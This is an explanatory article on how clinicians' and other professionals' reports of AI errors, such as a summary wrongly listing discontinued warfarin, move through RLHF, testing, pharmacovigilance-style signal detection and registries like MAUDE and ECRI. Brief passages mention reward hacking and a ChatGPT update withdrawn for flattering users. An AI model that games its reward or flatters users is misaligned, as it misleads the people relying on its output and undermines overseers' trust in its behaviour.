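# How professionals' reports of AI failures reach model training

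## What has to happen before a report can change a model

Practitioner feedback on artificial intelligence is information about how AI systems perform in real work, from the people who do that work. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and programmers now use large language models, programs that produce text on request, to summarise records, draft documents and write code. They see errors that the developers' own tests miss. Developers commonly say that this feedback improves their systems. This can mean that a company has only collected the reports, that it has changed the product around a model, such as the standing instructions the product sends with each request, or that it has changed the model itself by training it further.

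A practitioner is a professional who uses an AI system, or encounters its output, in their ordinary work. A failure report is a record that a system's output was wrong or harmful in a particular case, with enough context for someone else to examine it, so a complaint that "the summaries have got worse" is not yet a failure report. A training signal is any information that engineers use to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Feedback can be explicit, meaning a person gives it on purpose through a comment, rating or form, or implicit, meaning a company infers it from behaviour, such as whether a doctor kept, edited or deleted what the model wrote. Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret, because a doctor who deletes a line may be correcting an error or just shortening the note, and one who keeps a wrong line may not have noticed it.

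In a hypothetical case, a patient with an irregular heartbeat took 5 mg a day of warfarin, an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots). Three weeks ago her cardiologist replaced it with another anticoagulant, apixaban. An AI system then summarises her record and lists warfarin 5 mg daily among her current medicines. Anyone who acted on the summary could have her take both drugs, which risks serious bleeding. This kind of error is realistic. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed clinicians' comments on software that drafts notes from consultations, and 18.5% of the safety-related comments concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions.

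### How people's judgements enter training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that is given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, adds the name, then continues with stray fragments of web pages. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and most human judgement about good and bad answers is introduced at this stage.

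In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. In the warfarin case, the prompt would be the patient's record and the answer would be a correct summary of it. One such example has little effect by itself. Lambert puts a full fine-tuning set at around a million prompts, although a few thousand can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of tests.

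Comparing answers takes less work than writing them. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

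P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model scores summary A, which lists only apixaban, at 2.0 and summary B, which also lists warfarin, at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives A 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 82%. If clinicians chose A, training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the scores had been reversed, the formula would have given A only 18%, and training would have made a much larger correction. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, because the formula uses only the difference.

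A preference pair therefore records which output someone preferred, but not why or how serious the difference is. A clinician who rejects summary B because they think it could kill someone provides the same information as one who rejects it for its punctuation. Developers have tried adding the strength of the preference to the formula as a margin. Meta did this for Llama 2 but, according to Lambert, dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

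Developers then use the reward to train the model through reinforcement learning. As OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them according to the reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. When the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can also skip the separate reward model and update the main model directly from the pairs. Other rewards come from automatic checks of whether an answer is correct, or from users' ratings. All of these rewards approximate what people want, and a model can learn to earn a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking.

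### From the first complaint to the repair

Someone first has to notice the error. The clinician must know both that the cardiologist stopped the warfarin and that software wrote the line. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals review AI errors the way surgeons review bad outcomes, case by case and without blame. They warn that such reviews will tend to overlook near-misses in which clinicians did not recognise the AI's part.

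The next step is the report itself. On the form that Mui and colleagues propose, the clinician records the input, the output, the output that would have been safe, what went wrong and what harm could follow. They leave the model version, hidden instructions and system logs to investigators, reasoning sensibly that a doctor between patients cannot run a technical inquiry. The safe output is the most valuable field for training, since without it engineers know only that something was wrong. Ordinary product feedback rarely contains it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and says users seldom explain why something failed.

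The warfarin report contains a patient's record, so permission to use it matters as much as its content. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on data from its commercial products by default. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, however, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. An organisation can switch the button off for its members. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI does not train on business data unless the organisation opts in, but rating a response on an individual account may send the entire conversation to training even if the user has opted out. OpenAI (2026) states that it does not train on content from ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals. In the same announcement, it says that a network of more than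 260 physicians who reviewed model outputs for the company helped inform training. So if a hospital doctor mentions an error in passing while using the product and a recruited physician identifies the same error in a review, by default only the review can be used for training.

Someone must then sort the reports. Some describe errors, some request new features, and some come from users who expected the product to do something it was never built to do. Having more reports does not make sorting them easier. When programmers complained in early March 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse, the company at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

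Engineers next try to reproduce the failure, which is harder with language models than with most software. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request 1,000 times, at the setting where it always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects rounding, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* lists the number and version of the graphics processors as further causes. If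 a hospital resubmits a patient's record and receives a correct summary, that therefore doesn't show that the clinician who reported the failure was wrong, so the hospital needs the original output on file.

Privacy rules can prevent engineers from seeing that output. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an Anthropic account of an earlier run of faults, in which the company explained that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These controls kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed.

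The right response to a report depends on the cause, which may lie outside the model, as it did with the Claude Code complaints of 2026. Anthropic traced them to three changes. On March 4 it had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour, which made the tool seem forgetful. On April 16 it added an instruction that capped the length of replies. None of these changes altered the model's weights, and engineers had undone all three by April 20. The programmers were right that the tool had become worse, but retraining the model on their complaints would not have addressed the cause.

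The warfarin line could also have several causes. The hospital's software may never have passed on the order to stop the drug. The instructions may say "medications" without specifying current ones. The model may have accurately copied an out-of-date medication list. Or it may have had all the information it needed and misread it. Further training is an obvious fix only for the last of these, and even then a clearer instruction might be enough.

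The remedy also depends on who chooses it. Mui and colleagues distinguish changes to the model, in which they include retraining and prompt revision, from changes to the workflow. In one of their five illustrative cases, a model recommends an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with warfarin, and the corrective actions are an automatic interaction check, a prompt to monitor the patient's clotting and a pharmacist's review. None of the five cases ends in retraining. This is unsurprising, because a hospital can add a check quickly but usually has no access to a vendor's weights.

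Engineers must test the fix, since fixing one failure can cause another, and then release it, ideally to a small share of users at first. Finally, someone should tell the reporter about the fix. Anthropic published its findings on Claude Code and said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the fixes possible. The five-step review process of Mui and colleagues ends with tracking the corrective action and does not include a message back to the clinician. This omission has a practical drawback, because the person who saw the original error is well placed to notice whether it returns.

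### Where a report can end up

The same warfarin report can serve eight purposes, and each needs something different from it.

| Destination | What the report must contain | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or interface | The wrong line, and the fact that the record showed a stop order | No |
| Filter | A rule that software can check, such as "no drug with a stop date appears as current" | No |
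| Reference material | The outdated entry and its correction | No |
| Regression test | The full input and a clear criterion for passing | No |
| Rubric | Separate criteria for a good summary, with their relative importance | Only if the scores serve as a reward |
| Model answer for fine-tuning | The full input, a complete correct summary and permission to train on both | Yes |
| Preference pair | The full input, two summaries, a judgement between them and permission | Yes, directly or through a reward model |
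| Reward | The input, permission, and a score or a means of scoring new summaries | Yes |

Changing a prompt requires the least from the reporter. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) gives almost exactly this repair as an example. Engineers modified a prompt in Hyperscribe, an AI tool for writing medical notes, to separate past from current medication orders. A filter is more dependable where a rule fits, but it repeats every mistake in the order list it uses. If that list still shows warfarin as current, the list itself needs to be corrected.

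A regression test is a stored case that shows whether a repaired failure has come back. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and to write each so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also recommends testing cases where the behaviour that was wrong in the original failure would be right. Some patients do take two anticoagulants for a time, for example when a doctor starts warfarin before stopping heparin, and a test set that only penalises extra drugs would favour a system that leaves out real ones. Each test should also be run many times, because a summariser that still makes the error one time in ten will pass a single run 90% of the time, but will pass thirty in a row only about 4% of the time.

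A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Here the criteria would be that the summary lists apixaban as current, does not list warfarin as current, and says when the warfarin was stopped. The second would count the most. Engineers can use the rubric to grade a finished model without changing it, or as a reward during training, which updates the model's weights.

Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of the corrected summary, so if a clinician fixes the warfarin line but overlooks a wrong allergy, the model is trained to repeat the wrong allergy too. The two summaries in a preference pair should differ in little besides the warfarin, or the reward model may learn to score length or layout instead. A bare thumbs-down can serve as a reward, but it applies to the whole summary and does not show which line prompted it.

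Changing a model's weights is not always better than changing a product's prompt. A prompt change affects one product, and its owner can undo it in an afternoon. New weights affect every product built on the model, so hospitals that never reported anything also get the benefit, along with any side effects.

### Evidence that behaviour changed

The simplest way to check a repair is to compare the number of reports before and after it. If clinicians report 40 outdated medicines in the month before and 20 in the month after, the errors may have halved, or clinicians may have grown tired of the form and reported a smaller share of them. Fewer patients or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. Having reviewers count the errors in a random sample of summaries from each month removes the dependence on reporting, though other things may still have changed between the two months.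 Raw report counts are useful for showing that a problem persists.

A fixed test set keeps the inputs the same. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had models write notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Major hallucinations (invented statements that could affect diagnosis or treatment) fell from 4 to 1 between two versions of the prompt, with no retraining, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. Another change seemed sensible but raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. It had the model extract facts from the transcript before writing the note.

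Such a test can show that a change altered the output on specific cases, and it caught a harmful change before release. It is less informative about rare errors. If five hallucinations were equally likely to occur under either prompt, a split of four to one or more extreme would occur 37.5% of the time. By the same calculation, the fall in omissions would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. The 25 transcripts also cannot represent all consultations, especially after a team has repeatedly revised its prompts against them. Wider test sets have gaps too. The instruction that capped the length of Claude Code's replies passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop in performance. Scores can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, a set of research tasks,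 after staff fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software setup.

In a randomised comparison, which software companies call an A/B test, people are randomly given either the old version or the new one over the same weeks. Season, workload and the mix of patients then affect both groups alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the version. Detecting a small difference takes many summaries. If outdated medicines appear in 1% of summaries and the repair halves that, each group needs roughly 4,700 summaries for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, by the standard formula. The comparison also misses anything that nobody measures. OpenAI's A/B tests of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 looked favourable, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, which the tests had not tracked in enough detail.

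Even a well-run trial of two versions of a model cannot show whether practitioners' reports caused the difference between them, because an update can contain many other changes. OpenAI, for example, says its engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. To measure the reports' effect, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in whether the reports were used, and compare them on cases that neither was trained on.

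## Drug-safety reporting as the model for AI reporting

People who want clinicians to report AI errors often take pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, as their model. Regulators do this monitoring because trials cannot find every side effect. Studies before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants, who tend to have fewer other illnesses than the patients who later take the drug (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*). If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases. A test set of a few dozen consultations can miss rare AI errors for the same reason.

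### From a suspicion to a warning

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme. Health professionals and the public can report through a website, an app or the post, and professionals can also report from within some clinical software. According to the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, reporters need only suspect that a medicine caused a reaction. The agency wants reports of all serious suspected reactions to established medicines, even well-known reactions. For new medicines under additional monitoring, which carry an inverted black triangle in their leaflets, it wants reports of every suspected reaction. The scheme also covers medical devices, and the MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* includes software and artificial intelligence in that category.

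The American counterpart for drugs was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS. The FDA moved its data into a broader system, AEMS, on March 11, 2026, according to the agency's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. Regulators require drug companies to submit reports, and most FAERS reports came from these companies. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, put the volume at nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public.

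A valid report needs only four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. Few reports fail this test, but when Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, gathered cases from four Swiss hospitals, they excluded three cases because the records did not sufficiently identify the drug. In one, the suspected drug was recorded as an "Ayurvedic medication". The low threshold makes reporting quick, but a valid report can omit the cause. If the patient whose AI summary wrongly listed warfarin had taken it with apixaban and bled, her doctor could have filed a valid report that named both drugs but did not mention the summary.

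Staff then code the reaction using a shared dictionary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). Without it, a computer would count "threw up all night" and "vomiting" as separate reactions. A report also has a free-text narrative, which according to Ball and Dal Pan often holds valuable information that the coded fields lack. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event, creating duplicates. The MHRA tells reporters in *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction* that it can detect and link such reports. The FDA acknowledges that its data still contain many duplicates.

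Software next searches the database for signals, which are pairs of a drug and a reaction that appear together more often than expected from the rest of the database. Physicians, pharmacists and scientists then investigate whether the drug is a likely cause, using the reports, trials, published cases and population studies. They consider the timing and whether the patient's illness or another drug could explain the reaction. They also look for dechallenge, in which the reaction resolves after the patient stops the drug, and rechallenge, in which it returns when the patient takes the drug again. They then assign a category such as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely".

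These verdicts are less reliable than the categories suggest. A hospital study, *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, measured how closely independent judges agreed when using several standard scales for judging causation. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the World Health Organization's scale scored 0.36 and the Naranjo scale 0.20.

If the experts confirm a risk, the regulator usually adds a warning, lowers the recommended dose or restricts who should take the drug. It rarely withdraws the drug. None of these measures changes the drug itself, so they are more like changes to the product around an AI model than changes to the model's weights. According to the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance*, the agency also acknowledges every Yellow Card, publishes a monthly safety bulletin and gives manufacturers anonymised case details for their own analyses.

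### How the statistics work

Suppose a hospital regulator holds 2,000 reports of AI errors, of which 200 concern one model. Twenty of those 200 describe dose errors, compared with 30 of the 1,800 reports on all other models. Analysts put the counts in a two-by-two table:

| | Dose errors | All other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other models | c = 30 | d = 1,770 | 1,800 |

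Each report belongs in only one cell, so a report that describes a dose error and something else counts only under dose errors. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports that concern dose errors:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 200) / (30 / 1,800) = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc = (20 × 1,770) / (180 × 30) ≈ 6.6

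The two are close here because dose errors make up a small part of the reports in both rows. To allow for chance, analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval:

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ≈ 0.30

95% interval = exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × SE) ≈ 3.6 to 11.8

A study of two cancer drugs, *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, applied the common rule that a pair counts as a signal if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. The dose errors easily qualify. If every count were a tenth as large, the odds ratio would still be 6.6, but the interval would stretch from 1.03 to about 42. The lower end would still be just above 1, but the signal would rest on only two cases, so the three-report minimum would sensibly rule it out.

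Both ratios divide reports by other reports and leave out how many times anyone used the model, so a PRR of 6.0 doesn't mean that this model makes six times as many dose errors. Suppose this model had written two million summaries and the other models combined had written another two million. Clinicians would then have reported one dose error per 100,000 summaries from this model and 1.5 per 100,000 from the others. The PRR would still be 6.0, because users of the other models filed so many reports about other problems.

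For the same reason, an unrelated improvement can raise the ratio. If the vendor fixed a formatting fault that accounted for 100 of the 180 other complaints, dose errors would become 20 reports out of 100, and the PRR would double to 12 with no additional dose errors. A fault that all models share can also go undetected. If 10% of the reports on the other models concerned dose errors too, the PRR would be 1.0 however common the errors were. This is a serious weakness for AI, since models from different companies may well make the same mistakes.

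To calculate how often a drug causes a reaction, researchers need to know how many people took it and how many of them had the reaction. Spontaneous reports supply neither number, as *Spontaneous adverse drug reactions reported in a thirteen-year pharmacovigilance program* notes, so researchers who want a rate have to follow a defined group of patients. *Safety of lecanemab in real-world patients with Alzheimer's disease* did this for a dementia drug, dividing the number of events by the total years of treatment, and used FAERS only to screen for signals. An AI vendor has an advantage because its servers can count every summary. If the vendor shared that count, the regulator would know the number of uses, but still not the number of errors.

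### Missing reports and sudden surges

Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In five general-practice studies, that median fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions.

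Recent Swiss results look much like those of that review, which is now twenty years old. Swiss law obliges health professionals to report serious reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. Yet the four hospitals that Weber and colleagues studied sent an average of 18 reports a year between 2018 and 2022. By searching diagnosis codes and reading the patients' records, the researchers confirmed 200 drug-related admissions from half a year or less of data at each hospital, and estimated about 500 a year. Even if all 18 reports had concerned admissions, the reporting rate would have been under 4%. Checking a record took a median of one minute, and compiling and sending a confirmed report took eight.

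Reporting rates vary. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which doctors reported only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, and an Australian hospital where 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report. It would therefore be unwise to treat 94% as a constant and multiply every count by seventeen. The Swiss method also doesn't transfer easily to AI, because it found reactions that doctors had already recognised and recorded. A hospital could compare AI drafts with the notes that clinicians signed, but this would miss every error that nobody corrected.

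Under-reporting does not necessarily distort the odds ratio. Let r with a subscript stand for the reporting rate in each cell of the table, meaning the share of actual failures of that kind that someone reports. Leaving chance aside:

ROR in the reports = ROR among all failures × (r_a × r_d) / (r_b × r_c)

If clinicians report 5% of errors of every kind for every model, the reporting rates cancel out of the odds ratio. They also cancel if users of one model report errors half as often as users of the others, as long as they do so for every kind of error, or if clinicians report dose errors more readily than other errors, as long as they do so for every model. The odds ratio is distorted when clinicians report one kind of error more readily for one model only. If they become twice as likely to report this model's dose errors, and nothing else changes, the odds ratio doubles from 6.6 to 13.1.

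Publicity can increase the number of drug-safety reports. In 2017 New Zealand's drug-purchasing agency switched 45,000 patients on the antidepressant venlafaxine to a different generic version. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports that followed. Before the coverage, the national monitoring centre received an average of six a month. In four months when television news carried patients' complaints, the average was 79. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

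MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice symptoms and blame the drug. This is plausible, especially as the authorities maintained that the versions were pharmaceutically identical. But we can't tell from report counts alone how much of the surge came from expectation and how much from patients who already had symptoms and learned from the news that they could report them. Complaints about AI can also spread from person to person and still be correct. The programmers who complained about Claude Code in March 2026 were right that it had got worse.

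Official warnings can also increase reporting. French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after the problem received attention in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. The paper suggests that such rises may occur because professionals have learned about the problem, not because there are more reactions. This makes it hard to judge from reports whether a warning worked. If an AI vendor announces a repair and asks users to watch for the error, reports could likewise rise while errors fall.

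### Algorithmovigilance

Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, coined "algorithmovigilance" for the equivalent monitoring of algorithms in health care. According to Healthcare Innovation, he said on a conference panel that he first used the word at a research meeting in Portland, Oregon, when someone asked how hospitals would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. He set out the idea in a 2021 journal commentary. In a later presentation, Embí (2024) defined it as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care.

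Reports from clinicians are only part of this. Embí's main concerns were that algorithms learn from biased data and may work in one health system but fail in another. A clinician may be unable to see either problem. If software underestimates the risk for one group of patients by a few percentage points, each case may look right on its own, and only a comparison across many patients will reveal the error.

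Balendran and colleagues drew five principles from the analogy. The first is evaluation after approval. Hospitals would test a system on data from later periods, other institutions and other clinical settings, and study how it affects staff and patients. The findings would go into periodic updates like those drug companies must write.

The second principle is case reporting, open to patients, clinicians, hospitals, developers and anyone else in contact with the system. Balendran and colleagues ask for far more than four elements, including the software version, the hardware, the data processing steps, other systems that affected the output, the events leading up to the error and the working environment. A clinician could not supply most of this. More realistically, the clinician would provide something like the four elements of a drug report, with an AI system in place of the drug and a failure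 in place of the reaction, and software would attach the rest. The failure need not have hurt anyone, so reporting could begin before the first injury.

The third principle is standardisation of terms and data. The dose-error calculation assumes that someone has sorted 2,000 reports consistently. If three hospitals file the same fault as "wrong dose", "hallucination" and "medication list error", the signal splits into pieces that may each be too small to detect. MedDRA has terms for what happened to a patient, but an AI dictionary would also need terms for what was wrong with the output.

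Under the fourth principle, causality assessment, investigators would try to reproduce the error and then run ablation studies, which remove or replace one component at a time to find the one responsible. Balendran and colleagues mention retraining as an option "in some cases", and add that developers must check that the updated model does not perform worse on existing data. Retraining is the only step in their scheme that updates the model's weights.

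The fifth principle is to publish what investigators learn. Each system would come with a document that lists its known adverse events by seriousness and frequency and its performance for different groups of patients. A public database would collect events across systems. European drug information already uses frequency bands, from "very common" (at least one patient in ten) to "very rare" (fewer than one in 10,000). For the reasons above, case reports could not provide these frequencies for AI systems. They would have to come from the evaluations under the first principle, so a hospital that set up only a reporting form could not complete the document.

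### Testing the analogy

Reports on a medicine stay relevant for years because the molecule does not change. But a vendor may replace an AI model several times a year and revise its instructions even more often, so a report from March can describe a system that no longer exists in June. Medicines vary too, and the MHRA asks for the brand and batch number when someone reports a reaction to a vaccine. An AI report could record the version in the same way. Some medical AI also stays fixed after approval, since in 2024 regulators mainly approved what Balendran and colleagues call "locked" systems.

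This reply works, but sorting reports by version leaves few for each one. If the 20 dose-error reports came evenly from ten versions, each version would have two, below the usual minimum of three. Analysts would do better to pool the versions to find the problem and compare them afterwards. Updates can even help analysts judge causation. If dose errors begin with one version and stop when the vendor withdraws it, that is a kind of dechallenge across every hospital that uses the product, although the usual changes in reporting could still mislead.

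A drug's effect depends on circumstances such as the dose, the patient's age and any other medicines they take, and drug reports have room for these. A model's output also depends on its prompt, which can include a whole patient record as well as the user's question and the product's hidden instructions. The main difference is size. A doctor can write "5 mg daily" in a few seconds, but nobody can be sure that a summary of a long record includes the detail that misled the model.

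Keeping the full input solves that problem but raises a privacy problem. Balendran and colleagues note that drug-safety studies can use de-identified data, whereas analysing an AI failure requires access to patients' records. They suggest synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones) as one solution. Synthetic data may be enough for studying general patterns, but it is riskier for studying a single failure, because the artificial record may lack the unusual detail that caused the error.

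The best reason to think AI reporting could outperform drug-safety reporting is that engineers can replay a failure. Doctors have good reason not to give a patient a second dose of a drug that may have caused a dangerous reaction, but engineers can submit the same record to a model a hundred times without harming anyone. They can also change one thing at a time, such as marking more clearly that the warfarin order was stopped, and see whether the error disappears. These tests could settle some questions that drug experts can answer only with a judgement.

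Replay has limits, though. Outputs vary between runs, so a rare error may take many replays to reappear. The vendor must also have kept the old version and its instructions. And a replay can only show that the model tends to produce the error. Whether the error harmed the patient depends on whether anyone read the summary and acted on it, and determining that harm still takes the kind of judgement that drug-safety experts make.

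Finally, a model can be repaired. A regulator that finds a drug causes bleeding can warn doctors, but it cannot have the manufacturer remove that effect and leave the rest of the drug unchanged. An AI vendor can change a prompt, add a check or retrain the model. Clinicians still need to know about the fault in the meantime, because a repair takes time, may not work and can cause new errors. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends that developers decide before deployment what would make them return to an earlier version or retire the system. Retiring a system is much like withdrawing a drug, but medicines have no real equivalent of returning to an earlier version.

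Because AI models can be repaired, reports of their failures also need different information from drug reports. Drug regulators can do much of their work with counts and short narratives, because they usually respond with a warning. A report with only the drug system's four elements would contain none of the material that training requires, though with enough such reports an engineer could tell which cases to ask for.

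## Registries and reviews of AI errors in health care

A clinician in the United States who finds the discontinued warfarin listed as current can report the error to the hospital's own incident system, a patient safety organisation, MAUDE (a federal database of device problems), or the reporting network of ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology. All four existed before doctors began to use language models.

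### Where a clinician can report

Hospital staff already use incident systems to record falls, wrong doses and near misses. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added a flag for events that may have involved AI. When a report is flagged, a clinician who reviews AI cases and a monitor from the group's AI governance team join the ordinary safety review (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026, *AI Safety in Health Systems*). They look for the cause together with the tool's clinical and technical owners, who then carry out the remedy. Complaints about usability or fairness go to a separate repository.

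MedStar Health, another hospital group, has a similar option in its incident system. Raj Ratwani, who directs its centre for human factors research, called it "a weak solution", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Staff who see something go wrong may not connect it with AI, and so have no reason to use the flag.

The federal government certifies patient safety organisations to collect and analyse safety reports from many hospitals. When a hospital prepares an analysis for one of these organisations, federal law keeps it confidential and, with few exceptions, out of court. One of them, which ECRI runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, has gathered more than 8 million reports.

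The FDA runs MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to it, while clinicians may report but have no legal duty to (Price, 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*). MAUDE covers only medical devices. According to Joyce and colleagues, many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, so the software that summarised the warfarin patient's record might not be covered.

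ECRI's reporting network has taken reports of device problems since 1972. In *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, Taylor (2026) reported its extension to AI on August 26. The service is free and confidential, and it accepts reports of errors caught before they reached a patient. ECRI says its clinical and engineering experts investigate every submission and tell the submitter what they found.

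With the extension, ECRI released a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These shares of respondents don't measure how often the tools make errors, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The 35% who were unsure is probably the most useful figure, because tracking errors is part of these people's jobs. Respondents most often encountered AI scribes (37%), which may never appear in MAUDE because they are documentation software.

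### What MAUDE contains

The device rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions. According to studies that Price cites, manufacturers submit almost 97% of MAUDE reports, and users who report voluntarily submit 0.7%. Almost a third of reports arrive late, most of those by more than six months, and by then the company may have changed the software.

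*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and linked 823 devices to 943 reports. Of these reports, 319 concerned a laboratory system that identifies microbes and 275 concerned a blood glucose monitor with a phone app. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, which seems inconsistent with its own breakdown, in which the five largest product categories make up 87%. Either way, most AI devices have hardly any reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE reports for only 52 of 903 devices.

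As with drugs, report counts do not show which devices are dangerous, because MAUDE does not record how often each device is used. Babic and colleagues add that the makers of the two most reported devices may be more diligent about reporting than other makers.

The categories are unreliable too. Reporters classed 91% of the events as malfunctions and two events as deaths, but the narrative in both death reports gave no reason to blame the device. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after its software for analysing blood flow in the heart appeared to have missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer then investigated and traced the missed diagnosis to a human analyst.

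None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 610 did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Manufacturers often could not fill the gaps afterwards. For example, the maker of the glucose monitor recorded that one user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

More complete forms would still miss errors that show up only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. No single result can be proved wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. A gradual decline in performance as a device's patients change is just as hard to report. And if doctors find a tool useless and ignore it, nobody is likely to report a malfunction.

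Like drug reports, these entries contain little that engineers could use to train a model, and retraining may be the wrong remedy. Many of the microbe system's misidentifications seem to stem from gaps in its library of known microbes, and the obvious fix is to extend the library. Price also cites a study of FDA reports in which problems with how people used a device were four times as likely to harm patients as technical problems.

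### Reviewing one case in depth

A database entry seldom explains why a failure happened. To find the cause, Mui and colleagues propose case reviews modelled on surgeons' morbidity and mortality conferences. A review starts when a clinician's report, an audit or routine monitoring reveals a failure. Staff record the clinician's account and preserve the evidence: the tool's input, output and version, the user's role, the clinical context, what the user saw on the screen, and any logs.

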